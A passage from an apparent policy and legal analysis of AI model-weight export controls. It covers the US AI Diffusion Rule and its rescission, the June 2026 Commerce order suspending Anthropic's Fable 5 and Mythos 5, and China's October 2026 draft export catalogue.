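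BIS named two criteria. A destination's government needed measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and its companies had to operate in an environment that would encourage uses of AI in line with the interests of the United States and its allies. BIS did not explain how individual countries had met or failed them.

The exception also used a stricter nationality test than the encryption exception, under which location in an approved country can be enough. For weights, a company had to have its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, in one of the listed destinations. It could then hold the weights almost anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Country Group D:5.

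| Recipient | Place of storage | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| German company | Munich | No license, if storage is secure |
| German company | India | No license, if storage is secure |
| German company | China | License needed, denial likely |
| Indian company | Munich | License needed, presumption of denial |
| Indian company | India | License needed, presumption of denial |
| Chinese company | Munich | License needed, presumption of denial |

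A German company could therefore store a frontier model in Bangalore, but an Indian company could not store it in Munich. This had some logic, because a parent company can order a subsidiary to hand over files and its home government can put pressure on the parent. Officials therefore need to know more than where a server is located. But the test also treated a careful Indian company worse than a careless German one, unless the security conditions could offset the difference.

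### The security conditions

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived plain-text copy of the amendments, sets out those demanding conditions in full. A facility had to meet the security standard that the US government applies to cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The core server areas could not have windows. The site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

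The operator also had to vet its staff and run a program to detect insiders who might steal from it. It could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country or Macau, and anyone who had worked for a company based in one of those places needed additional checks.

The most specific conditions concerned the weights. The operator had to keep them on devices that no other organization used. It also had to examine every interface with access to them, decide how much data that interface needed to send out, and enforce a limit on its output rate. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API.

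For the one-terabyte model described earlier, six months works out to about 63 kilobytes, or roughly 20 pages of text, per second. A popular chatbot sends out far more than that, so the narrow API would have been the normal arrangement. The calculation treats every byte leaving the server as possibly part of the stolen weights. This makes sense for a hacker who has got inside, but a limit set this way does not stop distillation, which takes far less data than the weights.

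In AGORA's copy, these conditions apply to all weights sent under the exception, so they would apparently have covered a laboratory in Munich as well as one in Bangalore. Companies had until January 15, 2026 to meet them.

### Employees and cloud customers

A strict deemed-export rule would have disrupted work at American laboratories, which employ many foreign citizens. BIS exempted "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 other destinations. An Indian engineer on the permanent staff of a San Francisco company could therefore have worked with the weights without a license, but an Indian doctoral student visiting there for the summer probably could not have.

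The exemption did not depend on the employee's citizenship, so on its face it covered Chinese citizens too. But it lifted only the main license requirement and did not mention the separate anti-terrorism control that BIS had placed on the weights for Iran, Syria and North Korea. In this part of the rule BIS relied mainly on the employer, much as it judged foreign recipients by their headquarters.

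An Emirati company could set up a subsidiary in Texas, rent servers there from a cloud provider to train a model, and receive the finished weights inside the United States. None of this would be an export, but the subsidiary could then send the weights to its parent company within minutes. BIS responded with a *red flag*, its term for a circumstance that should make an exporter suspicious. A provider that helped to train a model covered by ECCN 4E091 for a customer headquartered in a country not on the approved list had to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to apply.

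A provider that ignored the warning risked liability for aiding a violation. The duty was useful because a provider can see a very large training run while it is happening, whereas BIS would probably learn of the finished weights only after they had left the country. However, the provider had little means of checking what a customer said about its intentions.

Renting servers to run a finished model and offering access through an API remained unrestricted. BIS intended these services to be the main way for foreigners in unlisted countries to benefit from frontier models. According to AGORA's copy of the rule, BIS promised approved data center operators that it would prohibit these services only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States.

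### Two lists in one rule

The rule had an approved list of 19 destinations and a restricted list of the D:5 countries and Macau, leaving most of the world on neither list. Companies in unlisted countries could buy chips within quotas, while the existing near-ban on chip sales to restricted destinations stayed in place.

For model weights, the rule worked essentially as an approved-country list, even though it divided countries into three groups. Indian and Chinese companies both faced a presumption of denial, although China was on the restricted list and India was not. That list mattered mainly to companies from the approved destinations, which could store weights in India but not in China.

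Officials can offer a country an intermediate amount of computing power by limiting the number of chips it receives. They cannot do the same with a weights file, because a company either has the complete model or does not. The intermediate option for models was access through an API, which BIS left unrestricted.

### The case for the rule

BIS based its case on the danger of a single diversion, because a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights could keep the model's full abilities indefinitely. The intelligence services had warned in 2024 that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support offensive cyber operations. BIS concluded that it should examine every transfer that carried an elevated risk, including transfers to countries with which the United States had no dispute. Chinese companies had already bought controlled chips through subsidiaries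 in other countries, which was some evidence that restricting exports only to listed countries would not prevent diversion.

Its other main argument was that slowing the spread of leading models would allow time to prepare. The models would reach the rest of the world in stages, as open models caught up and the reference number rose, and in the meantime officials and developers could learn what each generation could do and prepare defenses. On this reasoning, even a temporary delay is valuable, so the argument suits weights better than one for permanent denial would. But it depends on somebody using the time, and on closed models staying more than a few months ahead of open ones.

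The AI company Anthropic also backed the rule in April 2025 and asked the government to tighten parts of it, including the allowance of chips that companies in unlisted countries could buy without a license. It wanted more money for enforcement and easier access to chips for unlisted countries that adopted strong security measures.

### Objections and replies

Most of the criticism was about chips. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI, called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and said it would weaken American competitiveness by pushing customers toward other suppliers. Oracle predicted that Chinese companies would take over much of the market. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the government had rushed out a major change just before a presidential transition without properly consulting the industry. Microsoft was more moderate. In February 2025,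 it supported security standards for data centers but wanted the government to drop the quotas, which it said would lead friendly countries to doubt American supplies and turn to China.

The rule's official record (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) lists 67 public comments. That is few for a rule with a worldwide license requirement, although the government abandoned it two days before the comment deadline.

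Foreign governments objected to the list, which included only ten of the European Union's 27 members and left out Poland, Portugal, the Baltic states and Austria, among others. On the day BIS released the rule, the European Commission said that EU members were an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. The Polish government also protested. The EU's single market is supposed to let companies operate on equal terms in any member state. The headquarters test conflicted with this because it would have let a German company keep a frontier model's weights in Warsaw but barred a Polish company from keeping them in Berlin.

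Defenders could reply that belonging to a military alliance or common market does not show that a country can protect model weights from theft. Companies in unlisted countries could still use American models through an API, buy modest numbers of chips and apply for approval to run larger data centers. This access rebuts the complaint that the rule cut these countries off from AI, but not the complaint about their status. Some of them had joined US-led controls on exports to China or Russia, yet BIS had not told them how to qualify for the approved list for weights.

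The strongest objection to the weights control is that it may have delayed foreign access to comparable models only briefly. DeepSeek's results showed that a developer using far less compute than the threshold could produce a model close to the American frontier and then publish it. The control would still have protected the best closed models, but only their advantage over published ones, and nobody could say in January 2025 how long that advantage would last.

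### Non-enforcement and rescission

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave companies 120 days from publication, until May 15, to comply with most of it. The delay gave companies time to prepare and comment. It also gave the Trump administration nearly four months to cancel the rule before the deadline.

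On May 13, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and that its officials would not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. It promised a formal notice and a replacement.

The formal notice took another 18 months. The government's regulatory agenda soon listed the project under the title "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", but the text stayed in the regulations. CustomsMobile, a commercial copy of the federal regulations last checked on August 26, 2026, still included provisions that referred to ECCN 4E091. An exporter who looked up the law in that period would have found a worldwide license requirement that BIS had said it would not enforce. A cautious company still had reason to keep records of its transfers, because a promise not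 to enforce a rule gives less protection than a repeal. BIS removed the rule on November 19, 2026, the day its new rule on remote computing took effect.

### The May 2025 guidance and what remains

On the day it abandoned the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also published guidance based on older parts of the EAR, which restrict exports and assistance for certain military, intelligence and weapons uses. In one document, BIS warned that US persons may need a license to support, or work under contract on, an activity that they know may help train AI models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. It gave similar warnings about supplying advanced chips to cloud providers that would use them for such training.

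The May guidance did not depend on the AI Diffusion Rule, so it remained in effect when the rule went unenforced. Under the January red flag, an American cloud provider had to question any customer from outside the 19 approved destinations about a model above the threshold. The May guidance instead used a list of restricted destinations, so a Chinese customer raised special concern but an Indian one did not. It set no minimum number of operations, so this concern applied at any scale. The license requirement also depended on what the provider knew and on how the customer might use the model, which is harder to establish than the size of a training run.

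The guidance concerns chips and services for training and does not require a license to export the finished weights. Since the rescission, no entry on the US control list specifically covers the weights of general-purpose models. Closed weights in the United States are still subject to the EAR, but like most unlisted items, they can go to most countries without a license. Exporters still need a license for embargoed countries, parties on the government's restricted lists, and prohibited end uses such as weapons of mass destruction. BIS can also notify a particular company by letter that it needs a license.

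## The US order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used a letter of this kind to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, three days after their release. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The department withdrew the restriction 18 days later. No court ruled on the restriction, and it remains unsettled whether a person abroad who sends prompts to a model on an American server receives an export.

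### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its main requirement was that Anthropic apply for an individual license before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick expressly included deemed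 exports, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

Two more letters followed:

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | License needed for every foreign person | License needed for every foreign person |
| June 26 | No license needed for listed partners, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own | No change |
| June 30 | Requirement withdrawn | Requirement withdrawn |

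In the June 26 letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" named in an annex. Anthropic described them as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. American organizations had never needed a license for their American staff, so the letter's exemption mattered mainly for their foreign employees. For four days, it also let Anthropic's foreign engineers use Mythos 5 without a license but not Fable 5, even though Fable 5 was the version of the same model with stronger safeguards.

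Lutnick attached conditions when he withdrew the requirement. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, but National Law Review reported in July that Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US institutions.

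The letters do not give the facts behind the decision. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but his letter gave no evidence for it. What the public knows about what prompted the decision comes from Anthropic, officials and the press. Anthropic says the government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Hoefer also mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but it rested on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter.

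### How an is-informed letter works

BIS normally controls a new item by publishing a rule. With an *is-informed letter*, it instead tells one company that specified transactions now need a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment, and binds only that company. BIS had already used such a letter for chips in April 2025, when it required Nvidia to get a license to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. According to National Law Review, the only public record of that letter was Nvidia's filing for investors.

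Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the June letter had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but they do not have to approve a letter that imposes a license requirement.

HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that, under the June letter, Anthropic could apply for licenses through BIS's ordinary online portal and faced civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply. The requirement would last until BIS changed or cancelled it in another letter.

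An order sent by letter works better for a hosted model than for a shipment or a file, either of which may have left the country before the letter arrives. A developer that hosts its own model can stop all further use within hours, as Anthropic did, though it cannot recall the answers users have already received.

However, other developers learn very little from a private letter. Nobody outside the government could tell which abilities had led to the June order or whether a rival model had them too. Hoefer warns that a series of such decisions can come to work like a general rule that nobody has deliberately written. Mayer Brown suggests a middle course in which BIS would publish technical criteria under 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list. Every developer could then check its models against the same criteria.

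### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR. It authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security, and lists informing a person of a license requirement as one way to impose them. The paragraph mentions no countries, so on its face it fits a sudden worldwide order about a new technology fairly well.

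Its weak point is procedure. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. One was whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that, in their view, the section requires before officials identify an emerging technology. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) requested an answer by June 26, but the department does not appear to have published one. Kessler's testimony does not settle the point, because he was describing is-informed letters in general, while the members were asking about the conditions on this particular power.

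The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It allows BIS to require a license for any item subject to the EAR when there is an unacceptable risk of its use by, or diversion to, a "military-intelligence end user" in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown considers the risk finding defensible, given what these models could reportedly do in cyberattacks. But it knows of no earlier case in which BIS used these grounds to require a license for every foreign person, whatever the country or use.

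The best argument for a worldwide order is that spies would hide who they work for. A Chinese military-intelligence unit would more likely use a front company in Singapore or Brazil, and a developer that sees only an email address and a payment card cannot tell that company from a real customer. An order restricting only Chinese and Russian users would therefore block honest users but miss the spies the government was worried about.

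However, the same argument would justify a worldwide license requirement for almost any online product with a military use, which would leave the provision's country limits with little purpose. The order was also too narrow to achieve its aim. The EAR's definition of a foreign person excludes US citizens, permanent residents and companies incorporated in the United States. A front company registered in Delaware and staffed by Americans would have needed no license, but a Canadian programmer working on legal software did. Section 744.22(b) could probably support restrictions on users in the listed countries and on suspicious accounts elsewhere. To justify a ban on all foreigners, the government would need evidence that nothing narrower could prevent diversion, and it has published none.

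Both provisions allow the department to require a license for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, but neither defines remote use of a model as any of these.

### Whether API access is an export

BIS's cloud-computing opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 count against the order because they did not treat remote access by itself as an export. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that all three were still on the BIS website in June 2026. BIS can change its position, but a court would probably expect an explanation, and the department has not published one. The House had also passed a bill in January to extend BIS's authority to remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that authority.

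For a user in the United States, the dispute is over the meaning of *release*, since only a release of technology or source code can be a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that API access is not a release. A user of Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a release must reveal the technology, and that potential access is not enough.

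The government could reply that access gradually gives away the model itself, because a rival can distill it. Harvard Law Review counters that the EAR do not treat the release of a program's object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to something like the source code. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not count for software, it should not count for a model either. This is a persuasive reading of the present rules, but it does not show that distillation is harmless.

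The government has a more promising argument based on what the model produces. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the EAR's definition of technology covers information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for operating controlled cyberattack tools might qualify, whether an engineer or a model wrote them. Because the user receives the answer, the government would not need to show that the model itself had crossed the border. BIS left room for this argument in its 2014 opinion.

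But this reasoning covers only some answers. Summarizing a contract for a client in Toronto releases nothing controlled, yet Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, without naming any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop or use. Rozenshtein concludes that a ban on all foreign access can be justified only as prevention, on the grounds that Anthropic's safeguards would not block the dangerous answers. The legal argument then depends on how well the safeguards worked, which Anthropic and the government disputed.

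Harvard Law Review also argues that Anthropic could plausibly have claimed the exclusion for published material, because the public could use Fable 5. The defense looks weak, because Anthropic had never published the weights and users could not copy them.

Treasury's sanctions powers might not have served the government better. The department already uses them to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which grants these powers, bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

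Some lawyers found the order easier to defend. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the government's case that export controls have long covered intangible technology and exist to govern things like a model with both civilian and military uses. Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, but he wrote on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to infer the order's legal basis. He considered weights the clearest case for control. Harvard Law Review agrees that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology.

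The order therefore had its firmest basis for foreign employees who could open the weights files, the smallest group it affected. Its basis for cutting off ordinary foreign customers was much weaker, because the department had to treat either every session as a release of the model or every answer as potentially controlled technology. It had published neither interpretation before June 12.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

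One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in the federal district court in Washington on June 23. The company, based in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its product on Anthropic's models. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion's development team included Canadian nationals working from Canada. This mattered because the government could have argued that Anthropic, not the order, had cut off Legion's American staff, but it could not argue this about the Canadians.

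Legion asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of going beyond what ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, allow. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. The exemption for such materials is in IEEPA, so this argument would have mattered more if Lutnick had relied on that law.

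Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports the dismissal and mentions no ruling on the merits. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Anthropic was not a party to the suit. It was already suing the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, but it dealt with the June order through daily talks with officials.

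The outcome resembles that of the encryption cases, in which the government relaxed its rules before the courts reached a final ruling. The June order lasted 18 days, and few lawsuits reach a decision that quickly. Unless a judge grants an emergency injunction, the department could impose and lift several such orders without any court deciding whether it has the power to issue them.

### Sorting users by nationality

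Anthropic shut the models down for Americans because the letter took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Lutnick had not ordered that shutdown.

Anthropic could have checked a user's location more easily, at least roughly, from their internet connection and billing address, but location does not determine who is a foreign person. A Brazilian student at a university in Ohio is a foreign person, while an American on holiday in Brazil is not, and both may use the same kind of account. A German engineer in the US on a temporary work visa is a foreign person, but would not be with a green card. To tell these users apart, Anthropic would have needed to see passports or immigration papers and confirm that they belonged to the person using the account.

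Business customers make this harder. A hospital may build a model into software that thousands of its employees use, and the developer may see only the hospital's account. The developer would then have to trust the hospital to do the checking. BIS had told cloud providers in 2009 that they did not need to ask customers their nationality, so the industry had little reason to build a system for checking it. After the June letter, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they now needed one.

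A future order based on location, or on a list of suspect organizations, would be much easier to carry out. Developers could comply within hours without cutting off Americans, although determined users could still disguise their location.

### Foreign employees

The deemed-export rule was made for laboratories and factories, where few people handle controlled designs. At a company like Anthropic, many employees use the newest model every day for ordinary work, and the June letter treated them all alike. Rozenshtein observed that a control on access could keep out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem that worried the government. In the longer term, such a control could make it harder for American companies to recruit abroad.

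Chris McGuire, a former US official, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because of the likely effect on American business. The AI Diffusion Rule followed this approach by exempting permanent employees of companies from approved countries. The June 12 letter had no such exemption. Lutnick added one for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

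Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models, and that industry opposition kept the idea out of a June executive order on AI. But in a memorandum a week before the letter, the president told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to offer AI companies help with security, including staff vetting.

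The article proposes that the government publish a risk-based system for vetting foreign employees instead of excluding them all. It argues that the risk depends on what an employee's job lets them see. Someone who tests whether an unreleased model can help with chemical weapons may read export-controlled information in its answers, even if the model itself is not controlled. Access to weights, source code and unreleased models also carries more risk than use of a finished product with its safeguards on.

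Vetting by role would have spared most of Anthropic's foreign staff in June. It would not catch every spy, and checks could take months when a new employee's records are in another country. A country list would automatically treat a Canadian engineer differently from a Chinese one, while vetting would do so only if it turned up a reason. Companies need to vet Americans this way too, because an American insider can copy a file just as easily.

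### Speed and evidence

The government's main reason for acting at once was that the harm might be irreversible. If a foreign service was using Fable 5 to find weaknesses in American networks, a month of public comment would have given it another month to do so. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued that the order was a last resort. In his account, which Rozenshtein summarizes, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious problem, and Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He referred questions about that evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models.

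Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what the report described. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, with clear criteria and technical evidence. According to HEAL Security, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

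Hoefer identifies two theories of control behind this disagreement. Under an incremental-risk approach, the government restricts a model only if it gives an adversary abilities that other available tools do not. Under a capability-based approach, the government restricts any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic made an incremental-risk argument. The capability-based approach is easier to administer, because officials do not have to compare each model with other available tools, but it could justify restrictions on nearly every frontier model.

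Incremental risk seems the better test for a temporary order on a service the public already uses, since removing one of several equivalent tools denies an adversary very little. But Anthropic's comparison covered only the results in the Amazon report. The company described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 is the same model behind additional safeguards. A more complete failure of those safeguards would have given users capabilities they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in describing the problem as minor, and the government published no test results that outsiders could check.

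When the models returned, the restriction on foreigners was gone. Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also said CAISI had tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong. Fable 5 was again available worldwide, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what had changed to address the department's concern about foreign nationals. In effect, the department had used export law to get Anthropic to fix a safety problem.

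### Reactions abroad

The order did not distinguish between allies and adversaries. Even Canada received no exemption, and the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was testing them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the sudden withdrawal weakened the cyber capabilities of allied countries.

The European Commission responded that the controls "should not be discriminatory". At a lunch during the G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that if the United States could cut off access from one day to the next, it would harm American AI companies as well as the economies that relied on them. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI attended the lunch.

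Macron's warning about the companies is somewhat persuasive, because foreign customers had alternatives. National Law Review noted that Chinese developers were still publishing strong models in June and July that users could download and run themselves. A business that had lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks had a new reason to keep such a model as a backup, even if it was less capable. But Chinese models carry their own legal and security risks, and nobody has shown how many customers switched because of the order.

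### What followed

On June 26, the day of the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers, saying it did so at the government's request. No license requirement is known to have backed that request. The June 2 executive order also set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners.

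At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not take the voluntary route. The June letter therefore still gives developers a reason to cooperate, even though the department withdrew it. Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, a team to work with the government and computing power for government tests.

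Kessler also said he expected more rules on frontier models, but BIS has published none that requires a license for access to a trained model. Its November 2026 rule concerns advanced chips and the computing services that run on them. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* lists the withdrawal on June 30 as the last step in the Anthropic case. No similar order against another AI developer appears to have become public, but this is weak evidence that none was issued, because BIS does not publish is-informed letters. The public learned of the June letter because Anthropic announced it and reporters later obtained a copy.

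## China's draft export catalogue of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed requiring a license to export the weights of China's largest and most capable AI models. Under the draft, letting a person abroad send prompts to a restricted model would not count as an export, a question the American letters of June left open. But the draft goes further than the AI Diffusion Rule by covering training methods as well as weights, and it would require developers to get a license, though an easy one to obtain, before publishing a restricted model openly. So far, only a requirement to register certain exports is in force.

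The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued the draft as Announcement 48 of 2026. It would add 40 technologies to China's export catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. MOFCOM also answered reporters' questions about the draft, and its answers are the main guide to how it would treat each way of offering a model abroad. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reproduces them in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

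### Two classes of technology and no list of countries

China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export bans the export of prohibited technologies and requires a license for restricted ones. Companies can export other technologies without a license but must file the contract with MOFCOM within 60 days after it takes effect, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). The draft would put six AI technologies in the prohibited class and 17 in the restricted class.

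The ministries have revised the catalogue repeatedly since 2001. In recent years, they have mostly added methods for processing rare earths and for making magnets and battery materials (ChinaTalk, 2026). The current version took effect in July 2025 and already restricts two AI technologies, personalized recommendation and interactive interfaces (Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*). The ministries added both in August 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's American business.

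The catalogue names no countries, so a restricted weights file would need a license whether the recipient was in Pakistan or the United States. Officials could still treat destinations differently when they decide on individual licenses, without having to publish a list of countries.

MOFCOM has already promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in 2025. The promise covers exports that serve training, technology sharing or joint rule-making. It could become an approved-country list based on membership, but the ministry has not said what the extra convenience would be.

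The catalogue also has no clear equivalent of the American deemed export. MOFCOM says the deciding factor is whether restricted technology leaves China, so a foreign engineer who reads training code in Beijing does not obviously receive an export. China's separate Export Control Law, which governs military and dual-use items, does cover supplying controlled items to foreign individuals, according to Mondaq. But the law firm Akin points out in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that the catalogue is not part of that system.

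### Three tests for a large model

The draft restricts the "core technology" of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP).
- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- The model ranks in the world's top ten on public evaluations at the time of export.

Core technology includes the weights and key checkpoints, the underlying source code and the architecture. It also includes methods for improving training and running the model faster, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The American entry covered only parameters. Under the Chinese draft, even explaining an unpublished training method to a foreign company could require a license.

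The training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches the one the United States had used since 2023. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached it by October 20, 2026, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The test therefore probably covers no released Chinese model for now, but it would cover future models if Chinese developers obtained much more computing power.

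The test also tends to miss *mixture-of-experts* models, which many Chinese developers use to save computing power. In these models, only some of the weights process each token. Suppose a model has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses 95 billion of them for each token, and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens. If the 6*ND* formula counts only the weights in use, training takes about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. If all the weights processed every token, it would take about 4.3 × 10²⁶, or 25 times as many. A compute threshold therefore gives developers a reason to activate fewer weights. It could also lead them to train a smaller model on a larger one's output, unless the final catalogue counts the larger model's operations, as the American rule did in some cases.

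**Parameters.** The two-trillion test covers such models because it counts every weight, including those the model doesn't use for a given token. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models above the threshold: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Meituan and Z.ai had no models that large, but all had models near or above one trillion parameters. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). If other developers also build models that large, the test could soon cover most of China's leading models.

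Officials can check a parameter count more easily than a compute total because it is a property of the model file. But size is a poor measure of ability. Under this test, a mediocre model with 2.1 trillion parameters would need a license, but an excellent one with 1.9 trillion would not. Some developers could also keep their models just below the threshold, probably with little loss in performance.

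The third test, world ranking, could cover an efficient model that falls below the other two thresholds. DeepSeek's R1, for example, was far below both but might have qualified through its ranking in January 2025.

It is unclear which rankings count, because the draft refers to mainstream testing organizations and large industrial platforms in China and abroad but names none. Testing organizations often rank models differently. According to ChinaTalk, the measures include overall performance, specialized abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency, and the list is open-ended. A cheap model could therefore need a license because many people use it, and another could need one because it did unusually well on safety.

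Because the ranking applies at the time of export, a model could need a license in May but not in July, if newer models had pushed it out of the top ten by then. A developer might delay a transfer or keep a model out of public evaluations to avoid the requirement. The test also doesn't cover a new model that nobody outside the company has evaluated, though such a model may be the most valuable to send abroad.

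The American rule exempted closed models that had fallen behind the best open ones, but the Chinese draft appears to have no such exemption. MOFCOM says it will remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, which could have the same effect if done quickly. Until it does, a model with two trillion parameters would remain restricted however far it fell behind, unless its developer published it.

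### Models trained on sensitive data

Separate entries cover models, even small ones, according to the data used to train them. Chinese law has two classes of sensitive data. *Core data*, the stricter class, concerns matters such as national security and the foundations of the economy. The Straits Times summarizes the regulator's broad definition of *important data* as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

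Under the draft, companies could not export a model that they had trained on core data and used to provide services. They would need a license to export a model trained on important data. In both cases the entry covers the export of the model, so it can apply even if the training data never leaves China. For example, a hospital software company that keeps all its records in Shanghai could still need a license to send weights trained on those records to a customer in Brazil.

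Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions for important data. One applies if the public can lawfully obtain the data. The other applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data and three further conditions hold:

1. The data has not substantially improved the model's ability to develop core technology in the field concerned.
2. The developer has taken the necessary security measures.
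3. The model does not reproduce the data in its answers.

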